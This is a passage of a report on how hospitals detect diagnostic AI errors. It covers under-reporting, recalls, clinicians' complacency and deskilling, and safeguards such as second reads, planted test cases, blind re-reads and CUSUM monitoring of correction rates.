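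Diagnostic errors are probably among the hardest to capture. In *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals*, problems with diagnosis or assessment made up 0.8% of incident reports but 16% of the problems found by reviewing the records of patients who had died. The two sources cover different patients, but the gap is large. *Diagnostic error in the emergency department* explains that clinicians may not know an error has happened. This applies directly to an AI false negative that the clinician accepts.

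The effects of delay and under-reporting multiply. Suppose an AI's missed cancers will eventually harm 1,000 patients, with a mean delay of five years. By the end of a one-year study, harm would have appeared in about 94 of them. If hospitals recorded 3.6% of these cases, as in the Dutch study, there would be about three reports.

### What early recalls show

Recalls of AI devices often come soon after clearance. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices cleared by the FDA. Of these, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all devices cleared by the same route. Ren and colleagues found a median of 458 days between authorisation and recall, with the middle half between 263 and 1,092 days.

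A device that has passed its first year or two without a recall may still be unsafe. Many of the devices were new, so there had been no time for late recalls, which makes the typical recall look earlier than it is. Recalls also favour faults that users notice quickly. A program that fails to load or gives an impossible measurement can prompt a recall within weeks, whereas an AI that misses one rare growth pattern may appear to work properly for years. The median time to recall, 458 days, is far shorter than the five to ten years needed to see most deaths from missed prostate cancer.

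Most of the recalls (109 of 182) concerned diagnostic or measurement errors, so recalls can expose wrong results as well as broken machines. But an engineer who compares outputs can easily spot an error long before it visibly harms a patient.

### What a report needs to contain

Even a report of a missed cancer may not mention that an AI was involved. The Patient Safety Authority (2025), a Pennsylvania state body, asks hospitals to include the words "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description, name the software or device, and explain the full context. Without those details, someone searching a database for AI errors may never find the report.

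Sebin and Karaman Sebin want AI incident reports to state the product and its version, what it displayed, how the user responded and what happened next. Suppose a pathologist reports a man's biopsy as benign in 2026 and doctors find cancer in his bones in 2032. To work out whether the AI contributed, investigators need to know whether it examined his slides, which version did so, whether it flagged anything, and whether the pathologist saw the result before or after reaching a diagnosis. The hospital therefore has to store "not suspicious" results too, even though they seem unremarkable at the time.

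UK radiation rules now require an inventory of software that helps to interpret images made with ionising radiation. The Royal College of Radiologists explains that it must list the maker, the brand, the current version, and the years in which the hospital first installed the software and began using the current version. This would be of limited help in the man's case because the rules do not cover pathology slides, although the college suggests that departments also list their other AI devices. Investigators would also need to know which version the hospital used in 2026, and an inventory of current versions would only show the one in use in 2032.

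Running the old slides through the new software would not show what the old version displayed to the pathologist in 2026 either, because the new version might flag the cancer even if the old one had missed it.

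## Does clinicians' vigilance decline as they come to trust a tool?

Several experiments have found that clinicians who work with an AI sometimes miss errors they would have caught without it, although most of these experiments were small and contained far more AI errors than a hospital would see. It is much less clear whether clinicians gradually check less over months of ordinary use. The best-known study of long-term effects, on colonoscopy in Poland, found that after doctors began using AI, they detected less when working without it than they had before, but later studies did not find such a decline.

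### Complacency, bias and loss of skill

People often use "over-reliance" for three different problems. Automation complacency is reduced checking of an automated system that the user believes to be reliable. Automation bias is following the system's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Deskilling is a decline in how well clinicians work without the system.

| Problem | What a pathologist might do | Evidence that would show it |
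|---|---|---|
| Automation complacency | Glance at an unflagged slide instead of searching it, and never see the tumour | The same pathologist searches less than before, and more AI errors get through |
| Automation bias | See the tumour but report the slide as benign because the AI did not flag it | A correct opinion, recorded before the AI's output appears, changes to a wrong one afterwards |
| Loss of skill | Overlook a tumour while the AI is out of service, although they would have found it two years earlier | Results without AI are worse than before the AI arrived, in similar patients |

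In a concurrent read, complacency and automation bias can be impossible to tell apart, because both end in a missed cancer and nobody knows whether the pathologist saw the cancer. A second read can expose automation bias because the pathologist's first opinion is on record. In the reader study by Raciti and colleagues, one pathologist changed a correct diagnosis of cancer to benign after seeing a misplaced marker, which would be automation bias unless it was a data-entry error.

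### Why checking might fall

Users of an accurate AI get very little practice at catching its errors. In a survey by Browning and colleagues before the Articulate Pro study began, pathologists said they reported 11 to 30 prostate biopsies a month. A pathologist who reports 20 a month would see about 180 patients with cancer in a year. The AI flagged nothing in 2 of the study's 744 cancer cases. At that rate, this pathologist would see a complete miss about once every two years.

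Each correct output gives clinicians a reason to trust the tool. By the rule of three, a pathologist who has seen the AI flag 180 cancers in a row can reasonably put its miss rate below 2%. But this experience is biased, because when the AI and the pathologist both overlook a cancer, the pathologist remembers the case as another correct output.

Checking the tool's results also takes time and almost never finds an error. A thorough search of a benign slide takes just as long whether or not the AI has already classified it as benign.

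People can search less effectively when what they are looking for is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that volunteers looking for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1 in 100 did. An AI that sorts cases makes disease rare among those it doesn't flag. Without AI, about 72% of the patients in Articulate Pro had cancer. Among the 174 cases in which the AI flagged nothing, pathologists found cancer in two, or about 1%. That is a very large drop in prevalence, though pathologists may not miss cancers at the same rates as the volunteers missed objects, because they are trained to search and the volunteers were not.

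*Humans and Automation*, a review of research on how people use automated systems, reports that monitoring also depends on workload, the system's reliability and consistency, and how clearly the system displays its state.

### The first experiments on complacency

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested complacency in a simple flight simulator. For four half-hour sessions, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched for malfunctions. The system sometimes missed a malfunction, which participants were supposed to notice. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

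After about 20 minutes, participants were much worse at spotting a system's failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the system's reliability.

The second result suggests that people stop checking when something else needs their attention, so testing clinicians in a quiet room with no other tasks could make them look more vigilant than they are on a busy day in a hospital. A diagnostic AI with a fixed version is also likely to perform fairly consistently, which was the condition that led to complacency. Still, two hours in a simulator is weak evidence of how an experienced pathologist will behave after a year of using a tool.

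### What a lower correction rate does

Small changes in checking can have large effects on patients. Suppose an AI examines the slides of 10,000 patients with cancer and misses the disease in 3% of them.

cancers missed by both = cancers × AI miss rate × (1 − correction rate)

| Correction rate | Missed by the AI | Corrected by pathologists | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 300 | 270 | 30 |
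| 60% | 300 | 180 | 120 |

The correction rate falls by a third, but the number of patients with a missed cancer quadruples, because the share of the AI's errors that pathologists fail to correct rises from 10% to 40%. The AI's own miss rate is still 3%, and it would have to fall to 0.75% to offset this change. Halving it would still leave 60 missed cancers, twice as many as at the start.

The hospital could easily conclude that the AI had improved. It learns of the AI's misses mainly when pathologists correct them, so it would count 270 misses at first and 180 later. If it used the pathologists' final diagnoses as the reference standard, as Articulate Pro did, the AI's measured miss rate would fall from 2.7% to 1.8%. This would give the pathologists another reason to trust the AI.

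### Experiments with wrong AI output

Researchers can measure reliance directly by showing clinicians AI output that the researchers know is wrong. Sánchez describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI but the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

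| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones and doesn't include reading without AI, so part of the gap may be due to right suggestions raising the scores. The suggestions were also wrong 30% of the time, much more often than those of a tool in clinical use, which could have made radiologists more suspicious than usual or given them more chances to make mistakes.

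An eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews addresses missed cancers more directly. Ten NHS breast-screening readers examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. These figures are in effect correction rates. Of the 300 cancers that the AI missed in the example above, readers at these rates would also miss 87 without prompts and 183 with them. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

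The readers' eye movements changed only when the AI's prompts were wrong. This makes it less likely that they trusted the AI after seeing the tumour, but eye movements alone cannot show what they noticed.

Expecting AI help may be enough to change how clinicians examine a case. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a mammography experiment in which detection fell significantly when readers expected AI support. Similarly, the Articulate Pro pathologist put off ordering a stain because the AI's result was coming.

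Training did not fully protect physicians from a language model's errors in a randomised trial. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. One group received the model's ordinary suggestions, and the other received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six written cases. The second group reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training reduced the effect of the errors.

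Doctors also follow bad advice from people. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Replacing the AI with a confident colleague would therefore not necessarily remove the problem.

These experiments are good evidence that wrong output can mislead clinicians and that missing output can reassure them. But each experiment measured reliance over a short period, so they do not show whether reliance grows with months of use.

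### Colonoscopy in Poland before and after AI

Budzyń and colleagues looked for a change over a longer period. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

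In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it.

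| Period | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average.

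Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. If the effect is real, a change in habits seems more likely than a loss of ability, since doctors with decades of experience probably did not forget within three months how to recognise an adenoma. A doctor who has grown used to waiting for a marker on the screen might search less actively even when the AI is off.

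There are other explanations, though. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed. The study has no data on withdrawal time (how long a doctor inspects the bowel while pulling the camera out), so it cannot show whether the doctors hurried.

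The patients may have changed, because the detection rate with AI was lower than the rate before the tool was introduced, whereas randomised trials have usually found that such tools raise detection. However, the difference was not statistically significant, and the AI may have made up for only part of a real decline in the doctors' own searching.

Chance may also have contributed to the fall. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, from 39.7% to 27.6% and from 29.4% to 21.0%, while rates at the other two fell by 0.8 and 3.8 points. This pattern would be expected if the first two had, by chance, had an unusually good three months. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after), but there were too few to rule out a moderate decline.

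If the decline was real, some trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI. After AI was introduced in Poland, detection was 2.9 points higher with it than without it, but 3.1 points lower than before the introduction. A trial that only compared detection with and without AI after the introduction would have shown a gain.

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that its finding need not be a reason to give up AI. They distinguish automation bias, a failure of judgement at the bedside, from "skill reallocation", in which clinicians gradually practise a task less and turn their attention elsewhere. An endoscopist with a reliable AI might spend less effort watching every frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They think reallocation becomes unsafe only if the hospital does not preserve the skills clinicians need when the AI is missing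 or wrong. The distinction is reasonable, but the study did not measure whether the doctors had put the spare attention to better use. Three of the researchers replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses, not to give a definitive answer.

### Later colonoscopy studies

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 mm.

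| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After the AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. Neither group performed significantly worse after they stopped using the AI than before they started. Among the experienced doctors, three had higher rates at the end and three had lower ones.

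For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times as high after the AI as before it (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). At the lower end of that interval, the detection rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a decline of five percentage points. It does not support a decline as large as the Polish estimate (odds ratio 0.69), but that estimate was also uncertain, and the two studies counted different growths.

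Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Exposure to AI might therefore weaken unassisted searching only while it continues.

A three-year study at a single centre makes that explanation less convincing. The centre fitted half of its endoscopy rooms with AI, so colonoscopies with and without AI were done side by side, as in Poland. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies. In the procedures without AI, doctors who began with high detection rates continued to improve, and those who began with low rates showed no significant change. But doctors usually improve with practice, which could hide a modest harmful effect.

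Learning with AI may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better-quality colonoscopies than trainees who had learned conventionally. The study included only six endoscopists, so differences in talent could explain much of the result.

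The evidence so far casts doubt on the decline found in the Polish study, but nobody has repeated the study closely enough to refute it. These studies also measure what doctors find without AI, and a doctor could keep that skill but still stop checking the AI's output when it is available.

### Following the correction rate over time

The most direct evidence on declining vigilance would come from studies that follow the same clinicians for months and record what share of the AI's errors they correct. None of the studies described here did this, and such studies seem to be scarce. Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found only one direct study of skill after exposure to AI, the Polish one. The search missed the Norwegian trial, so it was not exhaustive.

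One obstacle is that a reliable AI makes few errors to study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 60% in the share of AI misses that clinicians correct, researchers would need about 32 misses in each period. If the AI missed 3% of cancers, they would need roughly 1,100 patients with cancer per period. If it missed 2 in 744, as it did at case level in Articulate Pro, they would need about 12,000, which the three hospitals together would take around six years to see.

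Researchers would also need a diagnosis made independently of both the clinicians and the AI to find the errors that the clinicians did not correct. Without it, they could count the corrections but not the total number of errors.

### What the Articulate Pro pathologists believed

Articulate Pro did not track the correction rate either, but its survey gives some idea of how much its pathologists trusted the tool. Eight of the 11 pathologists answered at the end of the study, each after reporting at least 50 biopsies with AI. All eight agreed that the AI did not generally miss suspicious areas, and all were confident that, in most cases where the AI flagged nothing, they would find nothing worse than PIN, an abnormal growth of cells that is not cancer.

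In the clinicians' ranking, the AI's most useful function was to support a benign diagnosis when it flagged nothing. One clinician wrote that it was "reassuring if benign".

This confidence was largely justified for cancer, judging by final diagnoses that were themselves made with the AI's help. But the AI missed over a quarter of cases of ASAP (small suspicious areas that do not prove cancer), so the confidence was not justified there. Browning and colleagues note that the AI's record in unflagged cases contrasts with the pathologists' opinion that a negative result was the most useful one.

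The pathologists were more wary of the AI's grades. Three of the eight worried that its suggested Gleason score might influence their own, and three did not. They may have trusted the two outputs differently because pathologists see disagreements over grade all the time, whereas a missed area may never come to light.

High trust does not prove complacency, because a pathologist can believe that the AI seldom misses anything and still search every slide. The published results also focus on the end of the study, so they do not show how much trust rose with use. But the survey shows that the conditions for complacency were present by then.

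### Fewer stains: less waste or less checking?

The study has better evidence about what pathologists did. When a slide looks doubtful, a pathologist can order immunohistochemistry, a stain that uses antibodies to colour particular proteins and helps distinguish cancer from similar-looking benign tissue. Jia and colleagues list it as a control against both false negatives and false positives.

Requests fell sharply at all three hospitals.

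| Hospital | Cases with staining, no AI | Cases with staining, concurrent AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 118 of 303 (38.9%) | 81 of 336 (24.1%) | 0.50 (0.35–0.71) |
| Site B | 35 of 136 (25.7%) | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 0.43 (0.23–0.82) |
| Site C | 50 of 125 (40.0%) | 23 of 111 (20.7%) | 0.33 (0.17–0.62) |

Browning and colleagues count the drop in stain requests as a benefit. Most requests arise because the diagnosis is uncertain, and they think the AI made pathologists more certain. On this reading, many of the earlier stains only confirmed what a pathologist would have concluded from a second look at the right spot. Dropping them saves money and laboratory time and gets results to patients sooner.

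The same numbers could also mean that pathologists checked less. A stain provides new evidence about the tissue, while the AI adds another reading of the image the pathologist is already looking at. If a pathologist is unsure about a spot and calls it benign because the AI did not flag it, the pathologist feels more certain without any new evidence about the tissue.

In that case the hospital loses two controls at once. Suppose pathologists recognise 210 of the 300 cancers the AI misses and use a stain to confirm another 60 they are unsure about, so that they correct 270 of the errors, or 90%. If they skip those 60 stains because the AI flagged nothing, the correction rate falls to 70% and the number of missed cancers rises from 30 to 90. A hazard log that lists the pathologist and the stain as separate controls would make the tool look safer than it is.

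The statistical adjustment does not show which of the two readings is correct. Browning and colleagues adjusted for the mix of final diagnoses because ASAP cases need staining much more often than others. But the stain helps determine the diagnosis. If a pathologist reports a doubtful spot as benign without staining it, the analysis treats it as a benign case that did not need a stain.

It would help to know which stains pathologists stopped requesting. If most were for cases with an obvious cancer elsewhere, or for spots that the AI had correctly flagged, the hospitals probably lost little. A fall in requests for doubtful spots in unflagged cases would be more worrying. Browning and colleagues do not break the requests down this way, but they say the patterns need further study.

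Only one of the eight pathologists agreed that AI might reduce staining requests, and six were neutral. They may have requested fewer stains without noticing, or the question may have been too vague to be informative. Requests for a second pathologist's opinion also fell at site A, from 8.3% of cases to 5.7%, but this could be due to chance.

The share of benign reports hardly changed, so less waste probably explains most of such a large fall in the use of stains. A few of the omitted stains could still have revealed a cancer.

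### When less checking is reasonable

Checking less can be reasonable, because a pathologist's time is limited. In Articulate Pro, pathologists found cancer in 2 of 174 cases that the AI had not flagged. If a full search of an unflagged case took five minutes longer than a quick look, full searches at that rate would take about seven extra hours per cancer. Most patients would probably want those hours spent. If a better AI left one cancer in 10,000 unflagged cases, full searches would take more than 800 extra hours per cancer, and pathologists might help more patients by spending that time on cancers that are hard to grade.

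The Swedish breast-screening trial deliberately reduced checking by having one radiologist instead of two read most mammograms, and interval cancers did not rise beyond the trial's preset limit. The researchers chose which checks to drop and measured the results, whereas clinicians who gradually check less on their own decide by how reliable the AI seems to them and rarely learn of the errors they miss.

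Clinicians can also trust an AI too little. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians may have gained little from GPT-4 because they dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, although the trial did not test this. *Humans and Automation* identifies false alarms as a common reason people neglect automated systems. In an independent test of a widely used sepsis alert, about 88% of its alerts were false.

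Wrongly dismissing an AI's correct flags can do more harm than failing to check for cancers it missed. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients with cancer, if pathologists wrongly dismissed 1% of the AI's 9,700 correct flags, they would miss cancer in 97 patients.

| Correction rate | AI misses that get through | Correct flags dismissed | Cancers missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 97 | 127 |
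| 60% | 120 | 97 | 217 |
| 0% | 300 | 97 | 397 |

At a correction rate of 90%, most of the missed cancers are ones that the AI found. Whether the hospital should worry about the second row depends on how many cancers its pathologists would miss without AI. If they would miss 500 of the 10,000, the tool helps even when nobody corrects it, but if they would miss 200, it does more harm than good once the correction rate drops below about 66%.

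Clinicians often do better with an AI tool than without one. The pathologists in Raciti and colleagues' experiment, for example, found more cancers with Paige Prostate than without it. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, from the American Gastroenterological Association, reports a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in US veterans' hospitals, which randomised whole facilities instead of individual patients. Adenoma detection rose by 4 percentage points at facilities that adopted the AI and fell slightly at the others. If the AI made doctors there less vigilant, the effect was too small to cancel its benefit.

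An AI tool can improve average results and still leave some patients worse off. In the eye-tracking study, readers using the AI were less likely to find the cancers it missed than when they read without it, even though the AI finds extra cancers in other patients.

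## How can hospitals keep clinicians checking and severity grades up to date?

The best-tested way to keep clinicians checking is to have them form an opinion before they see the AI's. In experiments, this made people less likely to follow wrong output, but sometimes also less likely to follow correct output. Training clinicians on known failures, planting test cases and having clinicians regularly read without AI are supported mostly by inference from related experiments.

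To tell whether a severity grade is still right, a hospital has to count errors, re-read some cases blind and decide in advance what would make it regrade a hazard, because better checking does not show this.

### Second reads instead of concurrent reads

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two arrangements. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 kinds of finding on 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first and could then revise it.

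| | Concurrent read | Second read |
|---|---|---|
| AI-flagged findings that the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The accuracy figures cover only findings on which radiologists seldom disagree. With so few participants, the differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

The second-read group changed only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's output, or about 5% of the answers that had disagreed with the AI. A second read seems to protect against the AI's errors partly by reducing the AI's influence overall. This is a drawback if the hospital bought the tool to find cancers that people miss.

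How much time checking adds is less clear. Both groups of veterinary radiologists took about 190 seconds per image on average. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of lung nodule reading and found that second reads added about 78 seconds per scan and concurrent reads saved about 11, though neither change was statistically significant.

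Whether the AI or the clinician gave an opinion first also made little difference to accuracy in *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians worked on diagnostic problems with a language model. Accuracy was 85% when the AI went first, 82% when the clinicians did, and 75% with conventional resources. These averages do not show how many of the AI's errors the clinicians failed to catch.

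Clinicians can still abandon a correct opinion after recording it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, measured an automation bias rate of 7%, counting cases where wrong AI advice overturned a correct independent assessment. A hospital that uses second reads can count reversals of this kind from its own records.

### Hiding the output until the clinician asks

Paige Prostate hides its results until the pathologist clicks an "AI button". Fogliato and colleagues cite experiments in which people saw the AI's advice only on request or after a delay. These designs improved performance and reduced reliance on the AI, but people took longer to decide.

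*To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that designs that made people think first reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that users often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

A frustrated pathologist can defeat the purpose of the AI button by clicking it as soon as each case opens. The hospital could check for this by logging how long pathologists look at the slides before clicking.

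A breast-screening system in Germany shows its warnings only when they might change the result. If a radiologist calls a mammogram normal but the AI finds it highly suspicious, the system prompts the radiologist to look again. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women. At least one radiologist used the AI for 260,739 of them. Radiologists saw the alert for 2,233 women and accepted it for 1,077, of whom 204 had cancer. The second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers without the alert.

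However, the system also tagged 59% of the AI group's mammograms as normal before anyone read them. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on these and 67 seconds on the rest, though normal mammograms are probably also easier to read. Among women whose mammograms were tagged as normal, radiologists found 13 cancers per 100,000 in the AI group and 23 per 100,000 in the control group, where nobody saw the tag.

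Less careful reading could explain that gap, but so could chance, because the rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers. The groups may also have differed, because the radiologists chose when to use the AI. The radiologists recalled slightly more of the tagged women in the AI group (1.2% versus 1.1%), which does not suggest careless reading.

Another option is to withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. Withholding these predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives. A safety team that grades a missed disease as major and a false alarm as minor might reasonably reject this approach.

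### Training on known failures

A pathologist who knows that the marker can land on healthy tissue has a reason to keep searching the slide. The Royal College of Radiologists advises suppliers to teach users where a tool tends to fail, such as on lung nodules next to the mediastinum (the central part of the chest). It also recommends that staff practise overriding wrong results outside patient care.

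*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, summarises a trial in which planted errors misled physicians despite their general AI training. The trial did not test training on the failures of a specific tool. This training takes staff time, and the hospital has to repeat it for new staff and after updates to the tool.

Clinicians may already be more wary of an AI than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision after a wrong first read if the first reader was an AI rather than a person. But they also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

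### Explanations, overlays and warnings

Overlays such as Paige Prostate's tissue map can help clinicians check the AI, unless the overlay and the marker fail together. Hagiwara and colleagues warn that different methods of explaining an AI's output can conflict and that clinicians can misread them. They propose treating such conflicts as a sign that an explanation may be unreliable.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of warning in a trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, and planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Some physicians also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. Physicians who received both scored 7.6 percentage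 points higher than those who saw the advice alone (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Qazi and colleagues tested the reminder and the light only together, so the reminder may have added nothing. Errors were also far more common in the study than in most clinical tools. If errors are rare and the light is nearly always green, clinicians could come to trust the light instead of checking the advice.

### Planted test cases

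A planted case is an old biopsy with a known diagnosis that the hospital slips into a pathologist's normal work. It might contain a cancer that the AI missed. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so planting known cancers among the unflagged cases might keep pathologists searching. At the rates in Articulate Pro, a pathologist who reports 20 biopsies a month would see 10 or 11 unflagged cases a quarter. Planting one cancer a quarter would raise the share of these cases with cancer from about 1% to about 10% and add less than 2% to the pathologist's workload.

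The idea that planted cases make pathologists more careful is an inference from experiments on visual search, and pathologists may learn to recognise the planted cases. The hospital must also keep planted results out of real patients' records, and should tell staff in advance that the tests take place. Even if planted cases don't make anyone more careful, the hospital can use them to measure the correction rate directly, because it already knows the right answers.

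### Periodic reading without AI

Regular practice without AI could preserve the skills that pathologists need to correct it. Results from colonoscopy studies conflict on whether such skills decline, so the benefit is uncertain.

In Raciti and colleagues' experiment, pathologists' sensitivity was about 8 percentage points lower without AI. If a department read 5% of its slides without AI, that difference would mean about four more missed cancers for every 1,000 cancerous slides. The department could avoid most of these misses by showing pathologists the AI's output after they record a diagnosis. A department that normally shows the output while pathologists read the slide could do this for a random 5% of its cases, which would give pathologists practice and let the department count how often they change their diagnosis after seeing the output.

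### What to count

The Royal College of Radiologists asks departments to name someone responsible for monitoring the AI. It asks that monitoring cover people, process and product: whether staff use the AI as intended, whether it processes every relevant image promptly, and whether its findings are accurate. Departments can first audit the AI in "shadow mode", with its results hidden from clinicians, and repeat the audit once it is in use.

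The college lets each department set its own sample sizes and thresholds. In its example, the rate of disagreement between an AI and radiologists over collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% between two audits, and the department reviews the affected cases.

A fall in disagreements can be just as worrying, because radiologists who stop checking will agree with the AI more often, which will make the audit results look better. The college's sample audit also counts a case as a true negative when the AI and the radiologist's report agree that nothing is wrong, so it would miss any collapsed lung that both had overlooked.

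For a hazard such as the misplaced marker, a hospital could keep four counts.

| Count | How the hospital gets it |
|---|---|
| Misplaced markers | The pathologist ticks a box when a slide has cancer but the marker is on healthy tissue |
| Disagreements, with reasons | The pathologist picks a reason from a short list when overruling the AI |
| Correct opinions abandoned | The hospital compares diagnoses before and after the AI's output in second reads |
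| Correction rate | The hospital checks how many known AI errors the pathologists corrected |

Pathologists' reasons for dismissing AI flags can help a hospital decide which cases to re-read. If a pathologist dismissed a flag because "the marker was on healthy tissue", the cancer may be elsewhere on the slide. In phases 3 and 4 of Articulate Pro, pathologists reported only 35 AI-flagged cases as benign, so a hospital could re-read every such case.

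Clinicians may still be checking the AI's answers even when they correct few of its errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without AI. When the AI was wrong, they reached the right diagnosis in 26 of 120 readings (21.7%). In 93 readings they gave the same wrong answer as the AI, but in 81 of those they had also been wrong without it. The AI may have misled them in the other 12.

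Many of the AI's errors were on cases that pathologists also found hard, so a hospital should track changes in its own correction rate on similar cases rather than compare the rate with 100%.

### Re-reading a random sample

To find cancers that both the AI and the pathologist missed, another pathologist has to re-read some cases without seeing the AI's output or the first report. If such a miss occurs in 1 of 500 cases, a random sample needs about 1,500 cases (3 × 500, by the rule of three) to have a 95% chance of containing at least one. That is about seven months of prostate biopsies at the three Articulate Pro hospitals combined. At ten minutes each, re-reading them would take 250 hours.

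The hospitals could do much less work by sampling only benign reports, because a completely missed cancer would be reported as benign. About 21% of cases in the concurrent phase were benign, so a miss in 1 of 500 cases overall would mean about 1 in 105 benign reports. About 315 re-reads would therefore be enough, taking 53 hours. This sample would not reveal wrong grades, which need a separate check.

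These numbers hold only if the second pathologist finds every missed cancer. If the second pathologist finds only 80% of them, the sample has to grow from 315 to about 390. A pathologist who knows that every case was reported as benign may search less carefully. Mixing in some known cancers would make this less likely and show how many cancers the second pathologist misses.

A sample of 1,500 re-reads can reveal a problem but is too small to measure its rate precisely. If the re-reads turned up one missed cancer, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 270 to 1 in 59,000 (95% interval). To judge whether the AI contributed, the hospital would also need to re-read benign cases from before it introduced the AI.

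### A chart for the correction rate

A hospital that relies on an annual audit can take many months to notice that clinicians have become less careful. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart updates a running score after every case. For example, a department that plants AI errors and expects pathologists to correct 90% of them could use the chart to learn quickly if the rate falls to 60%.

The score starts at 0. It rises by 3 when a pathologist lets an error through and falls by 1 when a pathologist corrects one, but never drops below 0. The department investigates if the score reaches 8.

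| Planted error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
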